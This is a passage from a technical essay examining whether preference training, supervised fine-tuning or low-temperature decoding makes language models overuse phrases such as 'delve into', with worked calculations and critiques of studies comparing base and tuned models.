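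The direction of the KL matters more if the model can't set each slot separately. In an extreme case, the model must give "delve into" the same probability in two equally common slots, while the target gives it 99% in one and 50% in the other. Minimizing the forward KL averages the percentages, which gives 74.5%, while minimizing the reverse KL averages the log-odds, which gives 91%. A strong preference in some contexts would spill over into others, more so under reverse KL. Real models can tell contexts apart, so the effect would be smaller, but shared weights make some spillover likely.

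The distribution over whole answers can have separate peaks, such as one for a formal style and one for a plain style. The two styles differ in dozens of choices at once, and a mixture may read worse than either. If training makes the model drop the plain style, words associated with the formal style can become more common together, even when they compete for the same slots. That would fit the rise of both "emphasizing" and "underscoring" in GPT-4o-mini.

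## What does low-temperature decoding add?

Preference training sets the log-odds between "delve into" and "explore", and the decoding software then draws a word. At any temperature below 1, the software first enlarges whatever lead it finds. Dividing the log-odds by T is the same as raising the ratio of the two probabilities to the power 1/T, and Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, write low-temperature sampling in this form. A 60/40 lead is a ratio of 1.5. At T = 0.1 the ratio becomes 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, so "delve into" fills 98% of the slots. The table gives the leading word's share for four different starting points:

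| Temperature | 60/40 pair before training | Same pair after training | 55/45 pair | Leader of twenty words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 55% | 6% |
| 0.7 | 64% | 88% | 57% | 6.5% |
| 0.3 | 79% | 99% | 66% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 98% | over 99.9% | 88% | 27% |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 80% comes from the earlier calculation, in which training at β = 0.1 added a reward gap of 0.096 to a 60/40 lead. Training and decoding multiply each other's effects because decoding divides everything that training has left behind:

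log-odds after decoding = (reference log-odds + reward gap / β) / T.

Training raised the log-odds of "delve into" by about 0.96. Decoding at T = 0.3 would raise the untrained pair's log-odds by about 0.95. If the two gains only added, "delve into" would reach 91%. It reaches 99% because decoding also multiplies the gain from training. Lowering T from 1 to 0.3 has the same effect on the reward's contribution as lowering β from 0.1 to 0.03.

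The formula also implies that decoding contributes a fraction 1 − T of the final log-odds, which is 30% at T = 0.7, 70% at T = 0.3 and zero at T = 1.

Low temperature adds little to a small lead when many words compete for the same slot. If the most likely of twenty near-synonyms has a 6% share, sampling at T = 0.3 raises it to only 9%. Low temperature can even make a word rarer. Suppose "delve into" has a 70% share in one fifth of its slots and a 30% share in the rest, for an average of 38%. Greedy decoding picks it only in the fifth of slots where it leads, so its overall share falls to 20%.

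### Cutting off the weaker word

Most decoding software can also remove unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods set the probability of every other token to zero and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one. This doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of any two tokens that are kept.

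*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) describes T = 0.6 and p = 0.9 as standard settings for benchmarks. If the software applies the temperature first, T = 0.6 raises the probability of "delve into" from 80% after training to 91%. That exceeds the 90% cutoff, so "explore" is never chosen, although without the cutoff it would have filled one slot in eleven. At T = 0.7, "delve into" reaches only 88%, so "explore" is still chosen 12% of the time.

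In real text, more than two words can usually fill the same slot. If "delve into" has 48%, "explore" has 12% and dozens of other words share the remaining 40%, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps both and removes only part of the tail. Truncation can therefore make an already strong habit fixed, but it can't start one, because words the model seldom chooses are among the first it removes.

### Words that have already appeared

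The more often a word has occurred in a text, the more likely it is to occur again. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found this pattern in English Wikipedia by counting tokens in stretches of 1,024. A model trained to predict such text learns the same pattern.

Models favor text from the prompt even where it makes no sense. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that models give any token in the prompt a higher score afterwards, even a random one. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the result to whole sentences in 26 models. They put a statement such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo, which made the statement about Paris a more likely answer. False statements had the same effect. The effect shrank gradually as models got larger, so the largest current models may show less of it.

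Low temperature amplifies the effect of repetition, as it does other preferences. Suppose each use of a word adds 0.5 to its log-odds in the next slot, and "delve into" starts with a 60% chance against "explore" at T = 1. If the model writes "delve into" first, the chance that it does so again in the second slot is 71% at T = 1 and 86% at T = 0.5. If it writes "explore" first, the chance of "delve into" in the second slot falls to 48% at T = 1 and 45% at T = 0.5. Averaged over both openings, "delve into" fills 62% of second slots at T = 1 and 73% at T = 0.5, compared with 60% and 69% without the repetition effect.

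So repetition mostly makes word choice consistent within each text and adds only a little to the word's overall rate. Readers may still notice a verb more when it appears three times on one page than when it appears once in each of three articles. Repetition would also fit Wu and colleagues' count, in which verbal tics roughly doubled over 20 turns of conversation, since the model's earlier answers stay in its context.

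At very low temperatures, a model's output can become nothing but repetition. In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), a model kept repeating one sentence, and the probability of the word "located" in that sentence rose almost every time. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) found this self-reinforcement strong under greedy decoding and much weaker under random sampling. One study reviewed in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) found that the output of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, starts to become nearly deterministic at about T = 0.1. These loops in small, old models are a more extreme failure than overusing a favourite verb.

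### One word at a time or the whole text at once

Low temperature sharpens the model's distribution one token at a time. Karan and Du point out that this is often mistaken for sharpening the distribution over whole texts, which can give different results.

Suppose the model gives "delve into" a probability of 40% and "explore" 60%. The text always continues the same way after "delve into", but "explore" has four equally likely continuations, so each complete "explore" text has a probability of 15%. At T = 0.5, token-by-token sharpening squares 0.40 and 0.60 and rescales them to sum to 1, which lowers "delve into" to 31%. Sharpening whole texts instead squares the probability of each complete text. The single "delve into" text gets 0.16 and the four "explore" texts get 0.0225 each, or 0.09 in total, so after rescaling "delve into" rises to 64%.

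Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give the exact difference for any two words a and b. To get the whole-text odds of a against b, one multiplies the token-by-token odds by

exp((α − 1) × (H_b − H_a)),

where α is the sharpening exponent, 1/T in decoding, and H is the Rényi entropy of order α, a measure of how widely a word's possible continuations spread. In the example α is 2, H is ln 4 for "explore" and zero for "delve into", and the factor is 4. The factor is 1 when both words have equally predictable continuations. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as Karan and Du's, constructs two-token texts for which the two kinds of sharpening give almost entirely different outputs.

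Chat software sharpens token by token because sharpening whole texts requires information about every possible continuation. Training can sharpen whole texts, and this is the ideal result when the reward is the model's own log-probability for an answer, as in the sharpening experiments by Mittal and colleagues. Sharpening during decoding never changes which word is most likely at a given position, but this kind of training can, if a less likely word has more predictable continuations. Stock phrases have predictable continuations almost by definition.

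### Do the habits need a low temperature?

If low temperature were the main source of verbal habits, they should mostly disappear at T = 1, where decoding leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Several leading models already run at T = 1 or don't let developers set the temperature. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, quotes an error from a GPT-5 model that rejected a temperature of 0.2 because only the default value of 1 is allowed. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the temperature and top-p settings whenever the model reasons before answering, which GPT-6 Astra always does.

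The same guide warns that Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions". It offers a prompt that bans "delve", "foster", "leverage" and "This isn't about X. It's about Y." The list doesn't show that Astra overuses every item, but OpenAI probably wouldn't have published it if the model had no verbal habits.

Anthropic set the default temperature for its models at 1.0 in 2025 and let developers lower it to 0. According to OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. Wu and colleagues counted 5.2% of that model's tokens as tics, so users can't have caused these by lowering the temperature. Users can still adjust some older models, since Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) mention requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with non-default values.

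This evidence is strong for recent models and weaker for the ones that made "delve" famous. ChatGPT's users in 2023 worked in an app, and API settings don't reveal the app's temperature. Low temperature may also have acted earlier in the chain. If a developer generates example answers at T = 0.5 with a model that splits 80/20 between two words, a new model trained on those answers learns a 94/6 split and keeps it at T = 1. Tomihari and Sato deliberately did something similar for reasoning problems, training models on samples from the sharpened whole-text distribution. The models matched or exceeded the accuracy of sharpening during decoding, which takes a lot of computation.

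Experiments that compare temperatures directly find modest effects. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) generated texts at T = 0 and T = 1 in two languages and scored them on broad dimensions of style, each combining many linguistic features. Each model's texts from the two temperatures clustered together. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) measured vocabulary variety in English and Czech as the share of different words in a moving window of 100 words. Vocabulary was at least as varied at T = 1 as at T = 0 in every case except DeepSeek in Czech. Several Anthropic models came close to human variety at both temperatures.

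*Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) prompted three models for the first word they associated with each of 490 cue words, 100 times per cue. Lower temperatures produced fewer different answers, and those that remained were the ones people give most often. This counts against decoding as the origin of odd favourites. Lowering the temperature makes a model's most likely word more frequent, so when that word is also the human favourite, the model sounds more ordinary. A verbal tic develops only if the most likely word is one people would choose less often, and that preference has to come from training.

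None of these comparisons counted individual favourite words at each temperature. Anyone with an open tuned model could do this by running the same prompts at several temperatures and counting how often it uses a word such as "underscore". If the number of slots where the word could appear stayed the same, a word that already fills 80% of them at T = 1 could gain at most a quarter more uses, even under greedy decoding.

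Tuning also leaves decoding less room to change word choice. Yang and colleagues measure a model's "branching factor", the effective number of next tokens it chooses among. At the start of an answer, it can fall from 12 in a base model to 1.2 in a tuned one. If the model were choosing between two words, a branching factor of 1.2 would mean probabilities of about 95.5% and 4.5%. Lowering T to 0.7 would then raise the more likely word's probability by about three percentage points. However, the averages include many places where grammar allows only one word, so the branching factor may be higher than 1.2 where there are real synonyms.

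Yang and colleagues also tested accuracy on science and engineering questions. Moving from T = 0.6 and p = 0.9 to T = 1 with no cutoff lowered the score of the tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 78.5% to 75.9%, and that of its base version from 78.0% to 63.5%. The tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell much further than the tuned 70-billion-parameter model, from 63.0% to 50.5%. Accuracy on these questions is a poor guide to how a model chooses between synonyms, but the last result shows that some tuned models are still sensitive to decoding settings.

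### The case of "not X but Y"

*Artificial Epanorthosis* reaches a similar conclusion about a whole construction: epanorthosis, the rhetorical figure of correcting oneself for emphasis, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." The essay argues that training causes models to overuse the figure and that generating text from left to right only amplifies the habit, because a model cannot go back and delete an emphatic correction once it has written one.

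The essay compares texts by three sizes of Claude with human texts in seven genres. The models used the construction 33.5 times per 10,000 words in speeches, compared with 14.9 for humans, and 1.3 times in informal questions and answers, compared with 8.2 for humans. The other five genres showed no significant difference, and the differences in speeches and in questions and answers would not remain significant after correcting for seven tests.

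The human figures may also be too high. Two annotators checked an Italian version of the detector and found that 82% of its hits in model text were real corrections, compared with only 17% of its hits in human text. If the English version makes the same errors, the models overuse the construction by more than the figures show.

In human speeches, the construction appears about once in 30 sentences, assuming 20 words per sentence. It is therefore the less likely choice in most places, so lowering the temperature would usually make it rarer. Low-temperature decoding could make it more common only if it were already very likely in a few kinds of sentence. This argument supports the essay's verdict better than the essay's own evidence does. The essay doesn't compare a base model with a tuned one or one temperature with another, and it describes its case against RLHF as inferential. It also cites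 Juzek and Ward as finding no evidence against the decoding algorithm, but their 2024 paper barely discusses temperature.

The essay's experiments with remedies bear more directly on decoding. Supervised training on 797 plainly worded answers cut the construction from 75.4 to 1.7 uses per 10,000 words in Italian texts by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. An earlier attempt with DPO on 570 pairs raised it from 60.3 to 68.9. Training can remove the habit, although that doesn't prove where the habit began. In another test, generating six drafts and keeping the one with the fewest corrections reduced the rate from 59.9 to 20.9. Greedy decoding would have produced six nearly identical drafts, so the software was sampling words at random, and the construction was still frequent.

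## What do the word probabilities of base and tuned models show?

Sharpening multiplies a base model's log-odds, and tilting adds to them. A researcher with a base model and its tuned version could measure both effects directly by taking text that people wrote before chatbots existed, stopping wherever either "delve into" or "explore" could come next, and recording the probability each model gives each option. Each of these places can be plotted as a point, with the base model's log-odds on the horizontal axis and the tuned model's on the vertical.

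*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, a 2026 paper on steering models during decoding, writes sharpening and tilting as one formula. In log-odds, the formula is a straight line:

tuned log-odds = slope × base log-odds + offset.

The slope is the sharpening factor, and the offset is the reward gap between the two words divided by β. The table shows the share of "delve into" in three invented slots with a slope of 3, an offset of 1, and both together.

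| Slot | Base model | Slope 3 | Offset 1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "explore" leads | 27% | 5% | 50% | 12% |
| "delve into" leads slightly | 60% | 77% | 80% | 90% |
| "delve into" leads clearly | 88% | 99.8% | 95% | 99.9% |
| Average | 58% | 61% | 75% | 67% |

A slope of 3 greatly changes every slot but raises the average by only two or three points, while an offset of 1 raises it by 17. Sharpening alone also keeps the line passing through zero, which means it can't reverse rankings, so many reversed rankings would rule out sharpening as the only cause.

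The mechanisms covered so far would produce different lines. Ideal preference training gives a slope of 1 and an offset. The rich-get-richer effect steepens the line without adding an offset. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model toward the ratio in the example answers. If that ratio is similar across contexts, the line has a slope below 1 and an offset.

Taking slots from the tuned model's own writing would favour the words that model tends to choose and inflate the offset. Testing only notorious words would also inflate it, so the test needs ordinary pairs such as "show" and "demonstrate" as well. With models such as Olmo 3, whose developers publish a checkpoint after each training stage, the test could separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference optimization.

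No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have drawn this graph for near-synonyms. Anyone with a base model could run a cruder test, because lowering the temperature only sharpens the model's existing word probabilities (*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, 2026). If the base model at a low temperature favoured the same words as the tuned model, sharpening would be enough to explain them.

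### Choices with a short list of answers

The closest measurement of a slope comes from code-writing models. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) scored how strongly models favored the syntax of a requested language over Python's. Scores were positive when the prompt asked for the other language and negative when it asked for Python. Instruction tuning widened the gap between these scores in all 15 comparisons, by 12% on average and 30% at most. A slope of 1.12 would move a 60/40 pair only to 61/39. Because the prompt named the language, the wider gap may also only reflect that tuned models follow instructions better.

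*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) measures something closer to word choice. Parikh asked 105 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree" and recorded the most common answer in each of 96 categories ("oak", for trees). He then gave the same prompts to open models at successive stages of training. The table gives the share of their answers that matched the most common answer in each category.

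| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Part of the jump after the base stage comes from learning to answer the question at all. To avoid counting this, Parikh compared the probabilities that each model gave to about six leading answers per category. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56–68% of categories, against 17% by chance. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo, supervised fine-tuning left that figure at 68% but raised the answer's average share of the six candidates' probability from 44% to 58%. Sharpening would have this effect, and a factor of about 1.4 would produce the increase if the other five candidates were equally likely.

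"Serendipity" is a likely exception. Asked to "pick a word", the 32-billion-parameter base model never gave it in 199 tries. After supervised fine-tuning it was the top answer, at 14%. DPO then cut it to 7% and reinforcement learning to 2%. Sharpening could explain the jump only if "serendipity" was already the base model's most likely answer, with a probability too low to show up in 199 tries. That is possible when any English word is a valid answer, but supervised training more likely moved the word ahead of others. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million supervised examples, but they could be the source.

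In all three models, supervised fine-tuning had a larger effect than preference optimization. *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, a 2026 study of whole answers, reports the same pattern. This fits poorly with an explanation of verbal habits that depends on raters' preferences. But preference data do little to favor or discourage "oak", and raters may care more about a paragraph's style than about which tree it names.

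A base model's preference can also change with the wording, so tuning has no single preference to sharpen. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, asked OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 for random choices, such as a digit or a die roll, in 15 tasks. They worded the start of each answer 100 ways, from "drum roll... your lucky number is:" to "According to my calculations, the number is", and collected 2,000 answers for each wording. For a random digit, one wording made the base model favour 7 and another made it favour 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the wording hardly mattered, and all 100 distributions resembled one that the base model had produced under some wording. Preference optimization and later training moved more probability onto that distribution's peaks.

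Some of this resemblance comes from the method. Samanta and colleagues searched 100 varied base distributions for the one closest to the fine-tuned model's, so they were likely to find a fairly good match. They also report that a distribution found in one model family predicted the behaviour of the other, which is harder to explain by chance. On the slope-and-offset graph, their result means that a slot's horizontal position depends on the surrounding text. In the base model, "delve into" could be less probable than "explore" in a journal abstract but more probable in a motivational essay. If tuning makes the model treat every prompt like the essay, it reverses the order of the two in the abstract but only widens the existing gap in the essay.

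### Word counts in Llama

The best evidence on ordinary words comes from counts, not probabilities. Juzek and Ward (2025) had Llama 3.2 3B Base and its Instruct version continue the first half of each of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020. They used GPT-4o to remove repetitive loops and comments such as "Certainly, here is ...", which left about 2.3 million words from Base and 2.2 million from Instruct. They then counted dictionary forms, so "underscore" includes "underscores" and "underscoring".

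| Word | Base, per million | Instruct, per million | Increase | Likely number of uses by Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 84-fold | 1 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 49-fold | 4 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 | 33-fold | 2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 29-fold | 7 |
| theanine | 0.6 | 10.7 | 18-fold | 1 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 | 17-fold | 10 |

The last column is an inference. All the Base rates that Juzek and Ward print are multiples of about 0.61, which must be the rate of a word that occurs once. Fourteen of the 19 words in their printed list have this rate. A single occurrence is compatible with a true average anywhere from almost zero to between five and six, so "nuanced" may have increased only 15-fold, or by far more than 84-fold. For "underscore", with seven occurrences, the range is roughly 14-fold to 73-fold. Ranking words by percentage increase also favors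 words that Base happened to use unusually rarely, so the largest increases are probably overstated.

The evidence is stronger for the direction of the change than for its size. Of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than Base, 813 were also significantly more common in Instruct's text than in the second halves the researchers had written. The 814 include 28 of 32 words that earlier studies had named as typical of chatbots. Base shows no sign of the best-known habits. It used all forms of "underscore" 4.3 times per million, less often than "underscore" alone appears in PubMed (8 per million). Llama's overuse of the verb therefore came from something after pretraining.

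Juzek and Ward attribute the change mainly to preference training. They acknowledge that Instruct also went through instruction tuning, training to use tools, and safety training, but say that none of these is known to make a model overuse words. Parikh's results cast doubt on that assumption, because supervised fine-tuning caused most of the change in his models. The Llama counts don't show which stage caused the increase, because there is no checkpoint between Base and Instruct.

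Counts also combine two quantities, the number of places where a word could appear and the share of those places it fills. "Firstly" and "secondly" rose together, which suggests that Instruct numbers its points more often than Base does. Instruct may also use "firstly" instead of "first" more often, but the totals can't show how much each change contributed. The 18-fold rise in "theanine", an amino acid found in tea, doesn't reflect a stylistic preference. As with "radar", Instruct's text probably stayed on the subject of the abstract where Base's did not.

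The increase in "underscore" can be roughly split into more slots for the word and a larger share of those slots. The word often appears as "underscoring" in a present participial clause at the end of a sentence. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarizes an earlier comparison of six models with human writers, in which instruction-tuned models used such clauses two to five times as often as people did. If Llama's slots for "underscore" grew by the same factor, the word's share of them must still have risen about 6-fold to 15-fold to produce the 29-fold increase. This estimate borrows a figure from other texts and assumes that Base uses these clauses about as often as people do, but it suggests that more slots alone can't explain the habit.

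An older test by Juzek and Ward does use probabilities, but over whole texts. In the 2024 study, they passed about 10,000 human abstracts, and ChatGPT's rewrites of them, through Llama 2 Base and Llama 2 Chat and computed what they call per-word entropy:

| Abstracts | Llama 2 Base | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| ChatGPT-written | 1.633 | 0.886 |

Juzek and Ward's figures probably measure average uncertainty about the next token. They read lower values as less surprise, and conclude that ChatGPT's style is more familiar to Chat than to Base. But their printed formula multiplies each token's probability by its logarithm, which gives at most 0.53 bits per token, so an average of 1.6 would require an implausible three tokens per word. Their reading would also mean that Chat predicts human abstracts better than Base, which is implausible because Base was trained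 only to predict text. If the figures do measure uncertainty, Chat is more certain than Base throughout, by 35% on human abstracts and 46% on ChatGPT's. That fits sharper distributions but doesn't show that Chat gives "delve" a high probability. Juzek and Ward also caution that features other than the overused words could explain the difference.

### Can sharpening make a rare word 84 times as common?

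If a word becomes 84 times as common only by being chosen for more of the same slots, it must have started with at most about 1.2% of them. In the most favourable case for sharpening, "nuanced" would have led with 1.2% while a hundred other words had just under 1% each. Lifting it to 90% would take a sharpening factor of about 35, compared with the 1.4 that fits Parikh's one-word answers. Even if the true increase was only 15-fold, a word that started with 6.6%, ahead of nineteen equally likely alternatives, would need a factor of about 17 to reach 90%. Sharpening that strong would make nearly all of the model's word choices automatic.

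Tilting can raise a word's probability from 1.2% to 90% more easily. The change adds 6.6 to the word's log-odds. With the reward gap of 0.096 implied by Juzek and Ward's raters, this requires a β of about 0.015, near the low end of published settings. If answers with the word won two comparisons in three, a β of about 0.1 would be enough.

Sharpening is a more plausible explanation if "nuanced" was already the most likely word in some contexts that Base rarely produced. Suppose Base writes "a more ___ understanding" twice per million words and fills the gap with "nuanced" 30% of the time and with each of seven rivals 10% of the time. That gives the observed 0.6 uses per million. If Instruct writes the phrase 57 times per million words and fills the gap with "nuanced" 90% of the time, the rate is 51 per million. A sharpening factor of about 4 would account for the rise from 30% to 90%, and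 the remaining 28-fold increase would come from Instruct writing the phrase more often.

But that increase also needs an explanation. Base rarely ended abstracts with remarks about a more nuanced understanding, and sharpening would have made such endings rarer. The same objection applies if tuning moved the model into a different register, such as that of a polished essay. A model that went from writing 1% of its abstracts in that register to writing all of them that way could use "nuanced" a hundred times as often, even if no word's odds within the register changed. But training would still have had to favour a style that Base seldom chose.

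An increase this large therefore requires training to introduce a preference for certain words, sentences or styles. That preference may come from example answers rather than from raters. The one exception is sharpening the distribution over whole texts, which can raise the probability of a less likely phrase but requires a reward for text the model already finds likely.

### Which tokens training changes

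*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) made the earliest systematic token-by-token comparison of base and tuned models. At each position, the researchers took the tuned model's most likely token and checked how the base model ranked it, given the same preceding text. At most positions, the token was among the base model's top five. The differences between the two models became smaller as an answer went on. *URIAL*, a shorter account of the same work, adds that most of the differences were in stylistic tokens, such as transitional words and discourse markers. Verbal habits would be among these.

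However, a token's place in the base model's top five isn't evidence of sharpening, because sharpening would leave the base model's first choice first. Every token that moved up from second or fifth place is a reversal of the base model's ranking. The method also tends to make the models look alike, because the base model predicts each token from the tuned model's preceding text. After three paragraphs of assistant prose, it will continue in the same style, which may be one reason the shifts shrink. Most positions in a sentence also offer no real choice of word, so agreement on "the" or "of" raises the total without measuring whether the models choose the same synonyms.

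Later work applied similar measures to training on mathematics and reasoning. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found few changes in token rank after reinforcement learning and many after supervised fine-tuning. *The Imitation Game* (2026) found that GRPO disturbed the base model's distribution far less than supervised fine-tuning did. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) looked only at positions where the base model and the reinforcement-trained one clearly differed. The tuned model's top two tokens there usually came from the base model's top three or four, so the models differed mostly in how they ordered a few plausible candidates. This fits a modest offset, which would produce small reversals between closely ranked tokens, whereas sharpening would not.

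That kind of training usually rewards correct answers, so the results show that reinforcement learning can leave most word choices unchanged, but not how a reward model fitted to human preferences would affect them.

Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested where reinforcement learning changes a model's token probabilities. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 64 tokens on each of 32 mathematics prompts, and a version of it trained with 200 steps of reinforcement learning scored the same tokens. The more uncertain the original model was at a position, the more the token's log-probability changed (rank correlation 0.95), and the most uncertain 5% of tokens accounted for half of the total change. Verma concludes that reinforcement learning changes the probabilities almost only where the original model was choosing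 between possible continuations.

Much of that pattern would appear even if training changed the log-odds equally at every position. Adding 1 to the log-odds of a token at 60% raises it to 80% and increases its log-probability by 0.29. Adding 1 to the log-odds of a token at 99.9% increases its log-probability by only 0.0006, because its probability has almost no room to rise. Measuring changes in log-odds would remove this effect. But readers see only the words, and a small change applied everywhere would show up mainly at uncertain positions, which include those with real synonyms.

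Verma also says that reinforcement learning "sharpens", but he bases this on problem-solving results. The trained model was right on the first attempt about two percentage points more often, and it solved 19 of 30 problems within 64 attempts, while the original solved 20. A difference of one problem is very weak evidence of how training changes a distribution, and it doesn't show whether training keeps the base model's ranking of words.

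### A study that finds no effect of tuning

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that post-training doesn't cause the recognizable style of AI writing. He chose 24 features, including headers, bullet points, semicolons, "delve into", "in conclusion" and "robust". For each, he divided its frequency in a model's output by its frequency in a sample of training text, usually about 30 million tokens from the Pile, a public corpus. A ratio of 1 means the feature is as common in the model's output as in the sample. Each model wrote 1,000 texts at a temperature of 0.7 in response to 15 essay prompts, such as one on the benefits and drawbacks of remote work.

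He then averaged the 24 ratios and compared four base models with tuned counterparts:

| Model | Base, average ratio | Tuned, average ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

Mahapatra concludes that alignment training neither creates nor worsens the divergence, because none of the differences is significant. Chance could explain the differences, but they could still be real, and three of the four averages more than doubled after tuning. The Mistral models also aren't a true pair, because the base model is version 0.3 and the tuned one is version 0.2.

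The average is also a poor summary because one extreme feature can dominate it. The tuned OLMo used headers about 2,100 times as often as its corpus, and that ratio alone contributes roughly 87 of the model's average of 104.6. With ratios this uneven, a test has little chance of detecting a consistent increase in the other features. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios would reduce the problem and would give equal weight to a feature used ten times too often and one used ten times too rarely.

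Only the average for Llama 3.1 8B fell after tuning, and the drop came from one phrase, "delve into". The base model used it about 178 times as often as it appears in the Pile. No feature of the tuned model had a ratio above 88, so tuning at least halved the phrase's frequency. Without "delve into", the average rises from about 5 for the base model to at least 7 for the tuned one.

That result still matters because it shows a base model overusing the best-known tic before any training on raters' preferences. The ratio of 178 has an unreliable baseline, since "delve into" occurs only about 18 times in 30 million tokens of the Pile. Mahapatra's claim that his baselines are precise applies only to features more than a hundred times as common. At most about a hundred uses in the model's 1,000 texts would produce that ratio, and a few texts stuck in a loop could account for many of them. But a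 base model might also write "delve into" often for ordinary reasons. Essays use it more than the Pile's mixture of code, web pages and books does, and Llama 3.1's training text probably included web pages written by chatbots.

Mahapatra emphasizes context shift, his term for the difference between essays and the corpus. A prompt for a detailed analysis draws on only a small part of what the model learned, where headers and "in conclusion" are common. He adds that such features make further ones more likely, since a text that starts with a header tends to continue with headers. Both effects are plausible and would inflate the ratios of base and tuned models alike. Human essays on the same 15 topics would have been a better baseline. Juzek and Ward had a human baseline because their models continued abstracts whose original endings were written by people.

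So Mahapatra's results conflict less with the Llama word counts than his conclusion does. Both studies tested Llama 3.2 3B, and in both the tuned version moved further from human writing. Juzek and Ward could detect the change because they tested each word separately, in more than two million words per model, whereas Mahapatra ran one test on a small, uneven set of features. The earlier comparison of six models also found that Llama's base versions imitated human writing better than its instruction-tuned ones. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) also found that instruction-tuned models used a narrower vocabulary, but it compared them with older base models, so the difference could be due to the models' age or to tuning.

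Mahapatra also tried to prevent the divergence during pretraining. Ordinary pretraining penalizes a model for giving the actual next token a low probability. He subtracted λ times the entropy of the model's predictions from that penalty, so that the model gained by spreading its probability more widely, and trained four models of 410 million parameters from scratch:

| λ | Average ratio | Perplexity | Distinct four-token sequences |
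|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 48 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 54 | 41% |
| 1 | 2.16 | 239 | 70% |
| 5 | 0.78 | 787 | 80% |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among when it predicts new text, so lower is better. Mahapatra recommends λ = 5 for its variety, but at that setting the model predicts text very badly, and much of the variety may be noise. With λ = 0.1, the average ratio is closest to 1 and perplexity hardly rises. Even an average near 1 can hide habits, because overused and underused features cancel out. At λ = 5, "landscape" fell from 19 times its corpus rate to 3.4 times, while "robust" rose from 3.5 times to 4.6. Neither the unregularized model nor the one with λ = 5 ever wrote "delve into". None of the four models went through preference training, so the experiment can't show whether that stage adds to the problem.

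### Open models as stand-ins

All these comparisons depend on models whose base versions are public, and those models don't always have the habits people notice in commercial ones. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted a Mandarin relative of "not X but Y" in 12 open checkpoints from five families, covering base models, supervised fine-tuning and, in two families, DPO. Human writers used it 0.94 times per 10,000 characters and commercial models 2.4 to 8.7 times, but ten of the twelve open checkpoints stayed below 0.5. Most of these open models never acquired the habit, so comparing their base and tuned log-odds would not show how it develops.

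## Do tuned models lose variety across the board?

Besides choosing between near-synonyms, a language model picks a number when someone asks for a random one, an approach when a problem has several solutions, and a side when reasonable people disagree. If training sharpens every slight preference, its answers in these cases should become less varied, as its word choice does. Researchers have studied these cases more thoroughly than synonyms, and most tuned models do lose variety, but it is harder to show that sharpening is the cause.

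### A favourite random number

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by the pseudonymous Janus of the AI safety company Conjecture, drew wide attention to the problem. Janus compared davinci, OpenAI's original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while the tuned model strongly preferred 97. On other prompts for random numbers, the tuned model's most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability between about 10% and 70%.

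Paul Christiano, who led early work on RLHF at OpenAI, guessed that tuning mostly teaches a model to stick with the answers it would have given at temperature zero, because those are the most likely to be correct. He suspected that sharpening, which multiplies all the model's scores by a constant, would have similar effects.

The random numbers don't fit this guess well. Sharpening davinci's preferences would have made 42 the favourite, and Janus found that the tuned model's ranking of the numbers appeared uncorrelated with davinci's. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI probably built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002 rather than davinci, but the two base models gave very similar random numbers.

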